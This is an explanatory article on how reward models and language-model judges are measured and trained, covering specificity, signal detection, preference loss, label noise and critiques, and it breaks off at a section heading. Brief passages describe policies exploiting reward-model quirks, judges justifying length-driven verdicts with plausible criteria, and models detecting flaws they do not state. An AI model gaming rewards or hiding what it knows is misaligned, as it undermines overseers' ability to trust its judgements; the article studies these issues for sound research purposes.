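# Can feedback sharpen an AI system's judgement of quality? Preference training, critique and their limits

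## What it means for an evaluator to tell better from worse

In artificial intelligence, an evaluator is a model that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by another model. Developers use evaluators to test and train language models, which are systems, such as chatbots, that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. During training, the model that writes the answers is called the policy. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the evaluator mistakenly gives high scores to a certain kind of answer, the policy can therefore learn to write that kind more often.

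Some tasks need no evaluator, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. People can, but they are slow and expensive for the number of verdicts a training run needs. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says automatic scoring is attractive because it estimates quality where developers have neither a checking program nor human judges. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) already counts model judges as infrastructure for testing, since one judge may support a scientific claim, a choice between two models and the selection of the best answer out of many.

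Evaluators come in two main designs. A reward model gives each answer a single number. Developers typically make one by further training a pretrained language model (the base model) on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one somebody preferred. A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in words, often after some reasoning. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and a context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and returns a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. The context matters enough that Usami and colleagues treat the same model under a different instruction as a different judge. A generative reward model combines the two designs. It is a judge trained to write an assessment before its verdict, and developers then use the verdict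 as a training signal.

A judge can score one answer on its own or choose the better of two. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), an early study of judges' biases, mostly had judges choose between two answers, on the grounds that a judge's absolute scores vary with context when there is no reference answer.

An evaluator can be trained on two forms of feedback, preference labels and critiques. Suppose two answers explain why the sky is blue, and one of them attributes the colour to reflection from the sea. A preference label records only that the other answer was preferred. A critique, a written statement of what is right or wrong in an answer, would add that the reflection explanation is false and that air scatters blue light more than red. Testing whether either form of feedback improves an evaluator's judgement requires a way to measure that judgement. The usual measure is accuracy, the share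 of labelled pairs on which the evaluator agrees with the label, but it leaves out much of what good judgement involves.

### Unequal answers and equal ones

Viswanathan and colleagues start from the observation that many prompts have several equally good answers. They write u(a) for the true quality of answer a, and let it take only whole-number values, so that many answers can share a level. They write r(a) for the score that the reward model gives. Two probabilities then describe the model:

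discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b), given that u(a) > u(b) )

specificity = P( r(a) = r(b), given that u(a) = u(b) )

Discriminative ability is how often the evaluator scores the better of two unequal answers higher. Specificity is how often it treats two equally good answers as equal, and a model that fails at this is oversensitive. Since scores with many decimals almost never coincide exactly, the working definitions include a tolerance ε, and any gap up to ε counts as a tie:

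D(ε) = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b) )

Spec(ε) = 1 − P( |r(a) − r(b)| > ε, given that u(a) = u(b) )

One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight candidate answers are right, and ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, scores them as follows.

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | men's singles | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | women's singles | 0.074 |
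| Barbora Strýcová | women's doubles | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | women's doubles | 0.042 |
| Robert Farah | men's doubles | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | men's doubles | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | none | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | none | 0.031 |

Each of the six champions fully answers the prompt, yet ArmoRM scores Djokovic more than two and a half times as high as Cabal, and it gives Cabal the same score as Hingis, a wrong answer. The six right answers and two wrong ones make 12 unequal pairs. ArmoRM scores the right name higher by more than the tolerance of 0.008 in 7 of them, so its discriminative ability here is 58.3%. Of the 16 equal pairs (15 among the champions and one between the two wrong names), only three have scores within the tolerance: Strýcová and Hsieh, Farah and Cabal, and Sock and Hingis. Specificity is therefore 3 out of 16, or just under 19%.

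A second reward model, Skywork V1, does much better on the unequal pairs, putting 10 of 12 in the right order at a tolerance of 3. But it scores Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, a gap of 18 points between two correct answers, and scores Sock slightly above Farah. A good part of the score is unrelated to whether the answer is right, and may reflect fame or how often a name appears next to the word Wimbledon.

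Accuracy misses this because of how test sets are built. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that accuracy over all pairs is a weighted sum:

accuracy = specificity × (share of equal pairs) + discriminative ability × (share of unequal pairs)

ArmoRM gets 10 of the 28 Wimbledon pairs right, or 36%. Excluding the equal pairs raises the figure to 58%. Most benchmarks exclude such pairs because they assume that one answer in every comparison is better, so they give specificity no weight. RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, does have a subset called Ties, made up of prompts with several correct answers, but by Viswanathan and colleagues' count it contributes only a sixteenth of the average score.

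On that subset, four leading reward models had a discriminative ability of 93.3% to 99.2% and a specificity of 35.4% to 45.2%, with a tolerance of a tenth of the spread of scores for each prompt. The low specificity figures call for some caution, because the calculation counts all the wrong answers to a prompt as equally wrong, so a reward model scores lower if it ranks a nearly correct answer above nonsense. The Wimbledon scores show that the problem exists among correct answers too.

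It is also what one should expect from a score on a continuous scale. Suppose each step up in true quality adds a fixed amount to the score, and suppose every answer also picks up a random nudge of at most half a step in either direction. The nudges can never push a worse answer past a better one, so discriminative ability at zero tolerance is perfect. Two equally good answers, however, practically never get the same number, so specificity at zero tolerance is nil. A tolerance of ε steps (between 0 and 1) helps at a price. For answers one step apart,

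D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2 and Spec(ε) = ε(2 − ε).

The average of discriminative ability and specificity is highest, at 5/6, when the tolerance is two thirds of a step. At that tolerance, discriminative ability has dropped to 7/9 and specificity has reached 8/9. In this idealised case, rounding every score to the nearest quality level would make both measures perfect.

A real reward model's scores do not show which answers belong to the same level of quality. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate these levels by running the reward model several times with random parts of its network switched off, measuring how much each score varies, and giving the same score to answers that cannot be told apart given that variation. They report that policies trained on these coarser scores often did better than policies trained on the raw ones. For a reward model called GRM, the procedure raised specificity from 41.4%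 to 78.5% but lowered discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%. The simple average of the two rose by about 11 points. But an evaluator can raise its specificity just by declaring more ties, and the average does not distinguish this from an improved ability to detect differences in quality.

### Discernment and strictness

Signal detection theory was made for this kind of problem. It comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, where researchers needed to know whether a person who reports more faint tones hears better or is just readier to say yes. The theory supposes that each case produces some amount of internal evidence. Good answers produce more of it on average than bad ones, but the two bell curves overlap, and the evaluator accepts whatever lies above a threshold, the criterion. Discernment is the distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

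d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are the share of good answers that the evaluator accepts, and false alarms are the share of bad answers that it accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The criterion is c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)], which is negative for a lenient evaluator and positive for a strict one.

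Take an invented judge that accepts 84% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, and two things that feedback might do to it.

| | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d′ | c | Right verdicts if half the answers are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Stricter | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| More discerning | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |

The stricter judge has the same d′ as before, so it is no better at telling good answers from bad. It accepts 31% of bad answers instead of half, and its accuracy rises by two points, but it also rejects 15 more good answers in every hundred. A developer who checked only the bad answers would miss that loss. A one-line instruction to be harder to please might have had the same effect. Only the judge that accepts 84% of good answers and 16% of bad ones has become better at telling them apart.

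An experiment by Usami and colleagues produced a result close to the stricter row. They built answers that each met a known number of a task's five requirements, then asked judges to compare them in pairs. When two answers met the same requirements, Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, named a winner in 25.8% of comparisons, and a stricter instruction reduced that to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the stricter instruction also reduced the judge's success in picking it, from 94% to 50%, and every miss was a tie. Usami and colleagues note that they ran too few strict trials to prove that discernment stayed the same. In a later test on 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, the same judge never preferred one of two identical copies under either instruction, so the test showed no benefit from the strict wording. The judge chose the better of two different answers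 82.4% of the time under the neutral wording and 58.8% under the strict one.

A judge can tell better from worse and still be too lenient. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item lists of claims. It rejected 0.1% of the claims that were present and accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. Those rates give a d′ of more than 4, which means the judge separates the cases very well, and a criterion of about −0.9, which means it sets its bar too low. Raising the bar would remove most of its errors without teaching it any more science.

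The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for GRM. A false preference between equals can go either way, so half of the oversensitivity belongs in each direction. On the bell-curve assumption, d′ is then about 2.4 for the raw scores and 2.2 for the coarser ones. Grouping the scores moved the threshold to a more useful place but did not make the model discriminate better, as expected of a method that involves no training.

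The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true for language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the theory to three small models that were answering factual questions, not judging anyone else's answers. The evidence was the probability a model assigned to its own answer, and in all 42 conditions it varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. When the widths differ, d′ computed from a single pair of rates changes somewhat as the threshold moves, so separating discernment from strictness properly requires several thresholds.

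Separating discernment from bias is sound, but Cacioli's showcase comparison of Llama-3-Instruct and Mistral leaves it less clear than he suggests which model has more discernment. Llama did better on a common measure of calibration, meaning the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, while Mistral scored higher on a version of d′ adjusted for bell curves of unequal width, 1.97 to 1.39. But Llama again came out ahead, 0.773 to 0.713, on the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold, which doesn't assume bell curves, and Cacioli himself warns that the Mistral estimate is unreliable.

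### Steady verdicts and valid ones

Counting hits and false alarms requires knowing which answers are good, and that knowledge is hard to get. Checking whether a judge is consistent doesn't require it, but Zhu shows that consistency can reveal little about whether the judge is right. He computed KR-20, a standard coefficient from educational testing that reflects how strongly the items of a test correlate with one another. The verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.5223, and perfectly correct verdicts on the same answers scored 0.5231. The coefficient mostly describes the test material: in simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the choice of answers alone could move it anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68.

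Another kind of consistency is giving the same verdict when something irrelevant changes, such as the layout or the formality of the tone. Most research on judges' biases tests for this. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that this is half of what a valid judge must do, because its verdict should also change when an edit alters the relevant quality. They call the rate at which the verdict correctly stays the same invariance (S), and the rate at which it correctly changes sensitivity (R). Neither rate limits the other. For example, a judge that returns the same verdict for everything has perfect invariance and no sensitivity.

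The test case is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, in either scope or strength. Scope is how many situations the claim covers. Changing "this basin" to "all basins" in "The method may improve performance in this basin" widens the scope, as does presenting a single observation as a standing property. Strength is how firmly the claim is stated for the situations it already covers. An editor increases it by deleting "may", dropping the conditions under which the effect appeared, or adding "substantially". Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, the register or the order of clauses.

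To produce the test items, a model from one family made a single small edit to a well-supported sentence. A model from a second family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed. Three human annotators, who did not know which sentence had been edited, then decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. Models from other families served as the judges. Humans made the decision about evidence because, in an earlier version, the checking model decided whether an edit had widened the claim and rejected all 12 valid edits to a claim's strength. Each time, it identified the change but judged it unimportant. Filtering the test this way would have kept only the changes that models already notice. Of 478 items, 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones survived.

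Each judge gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues set the cut-off so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. Averaged over seven judges, irrelevant edits changed the verdict about 5.5% of the time (an invariance of 0.945), and relevant edits changed it only 32% of the time (a sensitivity of 0.319). The finding is the low sensitivity. Invariance is high partly because of the choice of cut-off, so the contrast between the two does not show that judges are naturally steady. Treated as false alarms and hits, these average rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.1, close to that of the invented judge before its feedback.

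A judge's sensitivity has to be read together with how often it changes its verdict on irrelevant edits. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a higher sensitivity than GLM-4.7 Flash (0.245 against 0.168), but it also changed its verdict on 9.4% of the irrelevant edits, against 2.1% for GLM. As a result, d′, which combines the two rates, is about 0.6 for DeepSeek and 1.1 for GLM. This ranking is tentative, because with 96 irrelevant edits the difference is between nine changed verdicts and two. High repeatability did not mean high sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561, although it gave the same item the same grade on a second try only 41% of the time. Llama 4 Scout repeated its grade 97% of the time but registered only 9% of the relevant edits.

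Judges noticed added scope more often than added strength (0.383 against 0.262), and this was true of all seven judges. The difference of 0.121 was smaller than the 0.33 that Chen and colleagues had predicted, but above the 0.10 that they had set in advance as the point of refutation. But judges caught deleted conditions, a strength edit, 37.9% of the time, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. They caught deleted hedges least often, at 21%, and a sentence that has lost its "may" still reads fluently and shows no sign of the deletion.

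The study mostly used the small, cheap models in each family as judges, which limits what its results support. It also dropped two kinds of irrelevant edit, both of which lengthened the sentence, because the annotators could not agree that the meaning had stayed the same. The invariance figure therefore doesn't cover length, the best-known source of bias. The abstract reports a finding that pressure to be accurate pushes scope and strength in opposite directions, but the body lists that experiment as not measured. The same is true of the prediction that pooling several judges would raise invariance without changing sensitivity.

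Chen and colleagues investigated why ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the weakness. They trained simple models to predict the preferred answer in each pair from four public test sets, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and fragments of spelling. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 54.7% of the time on RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of its answers, 62.4% on both RewardBench and its successor, and 67.4% on the human votes of MT-Bench. In the original RewardBench, always picking the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. An evaluator could therefore get a fair part of its accuracy on these sets without judging quality. Chen and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the MT-Bench voters themselves chose largely by length.

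## What preference training teaches an evaluator

To turn a base model into a reward model, developers add an output that produces a single number and adjust the network until its numbers agree with the preference labels. The usual rule for this adjustment rests on an assumption about how labels arise, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write it as follows, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

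P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the top and the bottom by e^r(A) leaves an expression that depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. In practice, it minimises a quantity called the loss, which for one pair is

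loss = −ln σ(g), where g = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

Each small training step adjusts the scores, and the slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair affects them. The slope with respect to the gap g is −(1 − σ(g)), so each pair pushes its gap upwards with a weight of 1 − σ(g), the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite label.

| Gap before the step | Probability assigned to the label | Loss | Weight of the pull |
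|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 3 has about a tenth of the influence of a pair it is unsure about. Once the obvious cases are settled, most of the influence comes from difficult ones, so preference training could in principle make an evaluator's judgement finer. But the formula does not separate difficult pairs from mislabelled ones. If the model correctly ranks a pair with a gap of 3 and the label is wrong, the pair pushes the model in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.95, about twenty times the weight it would have with a correct label.

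### Random errors in the labels

Imagine a large number of pairs in which one answer contains an arithmetic slip and the other does not. If every label is right, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and no finite gap is best. Now suppose that chance flips 30% of the labels. The other 70% pull the gap up with weight 1 − σ(g), and the flipped ones pull it down with weight σ(g). The two forces balance when

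0.7 × (1 − σ(g)) = 0.3 × σ(g)

which gives σ(g) = 0.7 and g = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The gap is smaller than it would have been, but it has the right sign, so the evaluator still picks the answer without the slip.

The same holds when raters disagree to begin with. If a share q of raters would prefer answer A, and random error flips a fraction f of the labels, then A wins a share f + (1 − 2f)q. As long as f is below one half, an answer that most raters prefer still wins most of the labels on average. But random error increases the number of labels needed to detect that majority. With 30% of labels flipped, a 60% majority shrinks to 54%. It takes about 100 labels for a 60% majority to be two standard errors above an even split, and about 625 for a 54% majority.

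This requires the model to learn what similar pairs have in common instead of memorising each label. It also requires the flipped labels to be unrelated to the content of the answers, because an error that all raters share biases the labels in the same direction every time.

An experiment on public preference data suggests that the second condition often fails. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than forty public sources and tested training on an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not improve the reward model they started from. When people and language models checked the pairs before training, scores kept rising as the data grew. Random labelling errors would have slowed the improvement without stopping it, so many of the original labels were probably wrong in the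 same direction or recorded preferences unrelated to what the benchmarks measure. Scores rose further when the researchers also trained on pairs that had failed the checks, with the winner and loser swapped. Swapping reverses every label, so it should help only if fewer than half of those labels were correct.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Only the gap between two scores enters the loss. Let h be any function of the prompt x, and add h(x) to the score of every answer to that prompt:

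(r(A) + h(x)) − (r(B) + h(x)) = r(A) − r(B)

Every probability and slope stays the same, so no number of preference pairs can determine h. A reward model could score a clumsy sonnet 6 and a flawless proof 2 and still fit its training data perfectly. The labels also don't record whether the preferred answer was any good, because one answer is marked as preferred even when both are useless.

The prompt-dependent term h(x) does no harm when a developer compares answers to a single prompt, because it cancels out. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that many reinforcement learning methods use the difference between an answer's score and the average of its batch. When the whole batch answers one prompt, h(x) cancels there too. It does matter if a developer applies a fixed threshold across prompts, for example by discarding every answer that scores below 3.

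Preference pairs also say nothing about a property that never differs within a pair. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the answer cites a source. Each pair then changes the weight of a feature in proportion to

(1 − σ(g)) × (feature in the chosen answer − feature in the rejected answer)

If both answers in every pair cite sources, or neither does, the second factor is always zero and the weight stays where it started. In a neural network the features share parameters, so the effective weight may drift as other pairs change those parameters, but no label directly corrects it. Something like this may explain a result from Malik and colleagues, who trained their own reward models on two public preference sets. The Skywork set helped most with safety and with keeping to the topic, the Tulu set was better for factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average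 on every base model. They did not test the cause, but differences in which qualities vary within each set's pairs would produce this pattern.

The size of the gap between two answers' scores reflects how often raters agree on which is better, which may have little to do with how much better it is. If 99 raters in 100 prefer the version of an essay without a typing error, the best-fitting gap is ln(99/1), or 4.6. If 70 in 100 prefer the essay with the deeper argument, the gap is 0.85. A policy trained on these scores would gain over five times as much reward from correcting the typing error as from improving the argument.

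### Forced choices between equal answers

The standard loss has no label for a tie. A developer could enter a tie as half a win for each answer, which would make the loss lowest when the two scores are equal, but most preference datasets record a winner for every pair. Raters' choices between equally good answers tend to have causes, so the labels don't cancel out over many pairs as they would if raters tossed a coin. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

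Viswanathan and colleagues attribute such preferences to personal context, differing interpretations and bias, and argue that a policy can learn to exploit the resulting differences in score. Even if the preferences are random, some feature can happen to be more common among the winners in a limited data set. When the model scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69, and the model can lower it by using any such feature. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk for generative reward models trained only on whether the final verdict is correct. Length or formatting may predict the label, and the model can then base its verdict on either and write plausible criteria to go with it.

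### Results on errors that are easy to miss

RewardBench 2 is one of two benchmarks that test whether preference training helps evaluators with subtle differences. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the evaluator must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues produced the wrong answers differently in each domain. For factuality, they asked models to insert subtle errors, among other methods, and kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. For precise instruction following, they added a constraint such as avoiding the letter u and used a program to check each answer. They checked the mathematics answers by majority vote and then by hand, and generated off-topic answers from slightly altered prompts. In the sixth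 domain, Ties, every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between the two groups must exceed the spread among the correct answers. The factuality labels deserve the most caution because an answer is mislabelled if both checking models miss its error.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates content from style. In about four fifths of its pairs, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so an evaluator could not succeed by recognising the stronger writer. The remaining pairs contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the wrong answers. One pair explains Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until it is observed. The right answer says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward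 model called URM gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer, which added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. If these are read as Bradley-Terry scores, the right answer has a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong answer and a 46% chance of beating the long one.

RM-Bench has three versions of each answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and bullet points. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine combinations. Normal accuracy is measured on the three where the styles match, Easy accuracy on the three where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and Hard accuracy on the three where the wrong answer does. In 2024, the reward model with the highest average score, an early Skywork model, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, which is below the 50%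 expected from guessing.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from two models in the same series, both based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The developers trained the older one on about 80,000 pairs and the newer one on 26 million checked pairs, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. An experimental variant also learned from rejected pairs with the labels swapped.

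| Test | Older model (v0.2) | Skywork-Reward-V2 | V2 with swapped pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 70.5 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 74.2 | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 49.3 | 86.5 | 93.5 |
| RM-Bench, average | 64.7 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 86.5 |

The rise in Normal accuracy is the most informative, because both answers have the same style, so style cannot help the model choose. By comparison, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied a debiasing method to the training of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% and Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, but Normal accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 71.2%. That model relied less on style without becoming noticeably better at finding errors, whereas the newer Skywork model improved in both respects.

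The Skywork figures need some qualification. Version 0.2 is a low starting point for comparison, since an even earlier Skywork model with the same base had averaged 70.1% on RM-Bench. The new training pairs came from many public sources, and RM-Bench took its prompts from public test sets, so the two may overlap. The base model also mattered. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on the same 26 million pairs averaged 82.6% on RM-Bench, ten points below the Llama version. Malik and colleagues saw a similar dependence in mathematics, where reward models built on a small Qwen model did better than ones built on a Llama model ten times the size.

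A smaller experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues shows how much careful labelling matters. They started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and had people check additional pairs under three sets of conditions. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. With notes on the task and the qualities to look for, they raised it by 1.1. With a full protocol, which required a web search for factual claims and running the code in programming answers, they raised it by 3.2. In a related test, checking by language models alone added 0.1. The developers also looked for new pairs similar to those that the current reward model got wrong or was unsure about. They retrieved eight for each pair it got wrong and, for each of the others, a number proportional to 1 − p, rounded up, where p was the model's confidence in the correct label.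 The quantity 1 − p also sets a pair's weight in the loss.

Newer evaluators have not clearly overtaken the Skywork models on these two tests. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge based on Qwen3.5-27B a library of criteria and checking tools. The judge scored 85.0% on RewardBench 2 and 91.5% on RM-Bench, and extra material specific to each question raised its RewardBench 2 score to 86.0%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1% and 89.8% when simply asked to judge without the library, so a recent general model can come close to a specialised reward model. *RIGHTDIFF* claims the best results among open reward models, but its comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. It reports 76.1% on RM-Bench with Qwen3-8B, against 82.6% for the Skywork model with the same base, though it was trained on about 55,000 examples and Skywork on millions.

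An evaluator that scores well on both benchmarks may still struggle to make fine distinctions elsewhere. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also report results on IF-RewardBench, where an evaluator ranks several answers by how well they follow detailed instructions. The score is the rank correlation with a reference order, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored only 0.133, compared with 0.411 for plain Qwen3.5-27B and 0.513 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Precise instruction following was also the Skywork model's weakest domain on RewardBench 2, at 66.2%.

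### When the difference in quality is small

The error in the Schrödinger pair is easy to miss, but anybody who notices it will agree on which answer is right. With many other small differences in quality, people still disagree after examining both options carefully. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this case with speech recordings in *From Scores to Preferences*. They took collections in which listeners had rated the quality of natural, synthetic or distorted speech, and turned the average ratings into preference pairs. They trained several kinds of evaluator on 55,333 pairs, using Qwen2-Audio as the base model, and tested them on 9,240 others.

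A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranked 80.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 75.8% for a model trained to predict average ratings directly and 69.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge without special training. On a collection that neither trained model had seen, the reward model scored 77.7% and the rating predictor 72.2%. One likely reason is that different groups of listeners use a rating scale differently. If one group is a point more generous than another, that point cancels out in any comparison between recordings from the same group, just as h(x) does. The drawback is again that comparisons carry no information about absolute quality, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion to pairs may affect how well models learn it.

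The reward models made far fewer errors on pairs whose average ratings were further apart. Among the pairs with the closest ratings, even the best model ranked 40% or more in the wrong order, where guessing would give 50%.

Poor hearing on the model's part is one possible explanation. Another is that the labels themselves are unreliable. The researchers removed recordings with unreliable ratings but required every pair to have a winner, so a tiny difference between two averages was enough to produce one, and with other listeners it might have gone the other way. If a label has a probability q of naming the better recording, and the evaluator has a probability a of picking it, and their mistakes are independent, then they agree with a probability of

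a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

A measured error rate of 40% could mean that the labels are always right and the evaluator chooses wrongly 40% of the time, or that the evaluator is perfect and only 60% of the labels are right (q = 60%). Telling these explanations apart would require repeated ratings of the closest pairs by new listeners.

Cao and colleagues reduced some of the error by making the training reward of a generative reward model depend on the difference between the two ratings in a pair. A correct verdict earned a bonus, largest for the closest pairs, and a wrong verdict brought an extra penalty, largest for the most distant ones. On pairs whose ratings differed by half a point or less, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.7% on one collection of Mandarin recordings and from 57.2% to 58.9% on the unseen collection. These gains are small, and the model still misjudges about two close pairs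 in five.

More labels could help further where listeners do lean slightly towards one recording, but the number needed rises steeply as the majority shrinks. By the same calculation as for flipped labels, it takes about 100 labels to establish a 60% majority and about 2,500 to establish a 52% majority.

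## What critique adds to a preference label

A preference label carries at most one bit of information. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, note that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison to produce that one bit. Random errors shrink it further. If either answer was equally likely to win and chance flips a fraction f of the labels, each label carries

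1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f) bits

A preference label carries about 0.12 bits of information when 30% of labels are flipped. A critique can carry much more. One that correctly identifies which of 20 sentences contains an error, and which of five kinds of error it is, picks out one of 100 possibilities. That provides 6.6 bits if all 100 are equally likely.

The extra information helps because training on a label alone rewards every feature that distinguishes the winner from the loser. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for advertisements for Tips, a stress-relief game, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred answer B because answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. The expert also noted that B failed to mention playing in advance, which the user had asked for. Training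 on the label alone would reward B's emoji and numbered options along with its compliance with the limit, and would even reward B for omitting the message about playing in advance. The expert's critique identifies which differences were relevant and records a fault in the winning answer, neither of which a label can do.

Critiques can be wrong too. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write deliberately flawed summaries and then check other people's criticisms of them. The writers considered 73% of the criticisms valid. When people compared two critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two answers.

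Developers can train a model to imitate critiques that people have written, or they can have it write its own and reward it when those critiques lead to a correct verdict, improve a revised answer or match the reasons people gave.

### Imitation, and flaws that a model detects but does not state

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI took the first approach. They had people critique summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage, and trained models to reproduce the critiques. The models also learned to write summaries, estimate whether a summary contained a flaw, and revise a summary in response to a critique. Readers who saw eight model-written critiques found a planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without help. Human critiques helped more than the models' did.

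Imitation is an indirect way to improve an evaluator, because it trains the model to reproduce a critique's wording and order as well as its content. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used imitation as a baseline. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on seven evaluator benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 61.4% after it was trained on 12,000 human critiques, while the larger Gemma3-12B's rose from 63.1% to 65.2%.

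Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. They compared three abilities by the quality of the answers each produces. For generation, the model writes one answer. For discrimination, it writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw. For critique, it writes two answers and a critique of each. A person then rates how serious each stated flaw is, and the answer with the lower rating is kept. An unhelpful critique gets the lowest rating.

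One of their measures is how often the selected answer beats the first of the two, with a tie counting as half a win. Perfect selection scores 75%. Half the time the first answer is already the better one, which gives a tie, and the other half the second answer wins:

½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

If the selector picks the better answer in a pair with probability a, the win rate is ¼ + a/2. Suppose the win rate is 65% when a model selects by its own estimate and 60% when a person selects using the model's critiques. The model then picks the better answer in 80% of pairs, and the person does so in 70%. The five-point difference in win rate is the gap between discrimination and critique.

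In the summarisation task this gap was positive and stayed about the same size as the models became more capable. It was also positive for 3-SAT, a puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The gap was negative for adding six-digit numbers and answering multiple-choice questions about a text, where critiques selected better answers than the model's own estimates did. A negative gap is possible because a person or a program checks each critique, so the model can benefit from raising a flaw it is unsure about.

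A positive gap means that the model can pick out some bad answers without naming a valid flaw in them, so anyone who relies on its written critiques loses that information. Saunders and colleagues took the gap as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not put into words, but they also described a less interesting explanation. A model might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller tends to produce worse summaries. It could then judge a summary correctly without having found any flaw to report.

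These results come from 2022 models that learned only by imitation. OpenAI added reinforcement learning when it trained CriticGPT (2024), a model that critiqued code. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning mostly produced better critics than imitation did, but that the result depended heavily on what the reward measured.

### Rewarding a better revision

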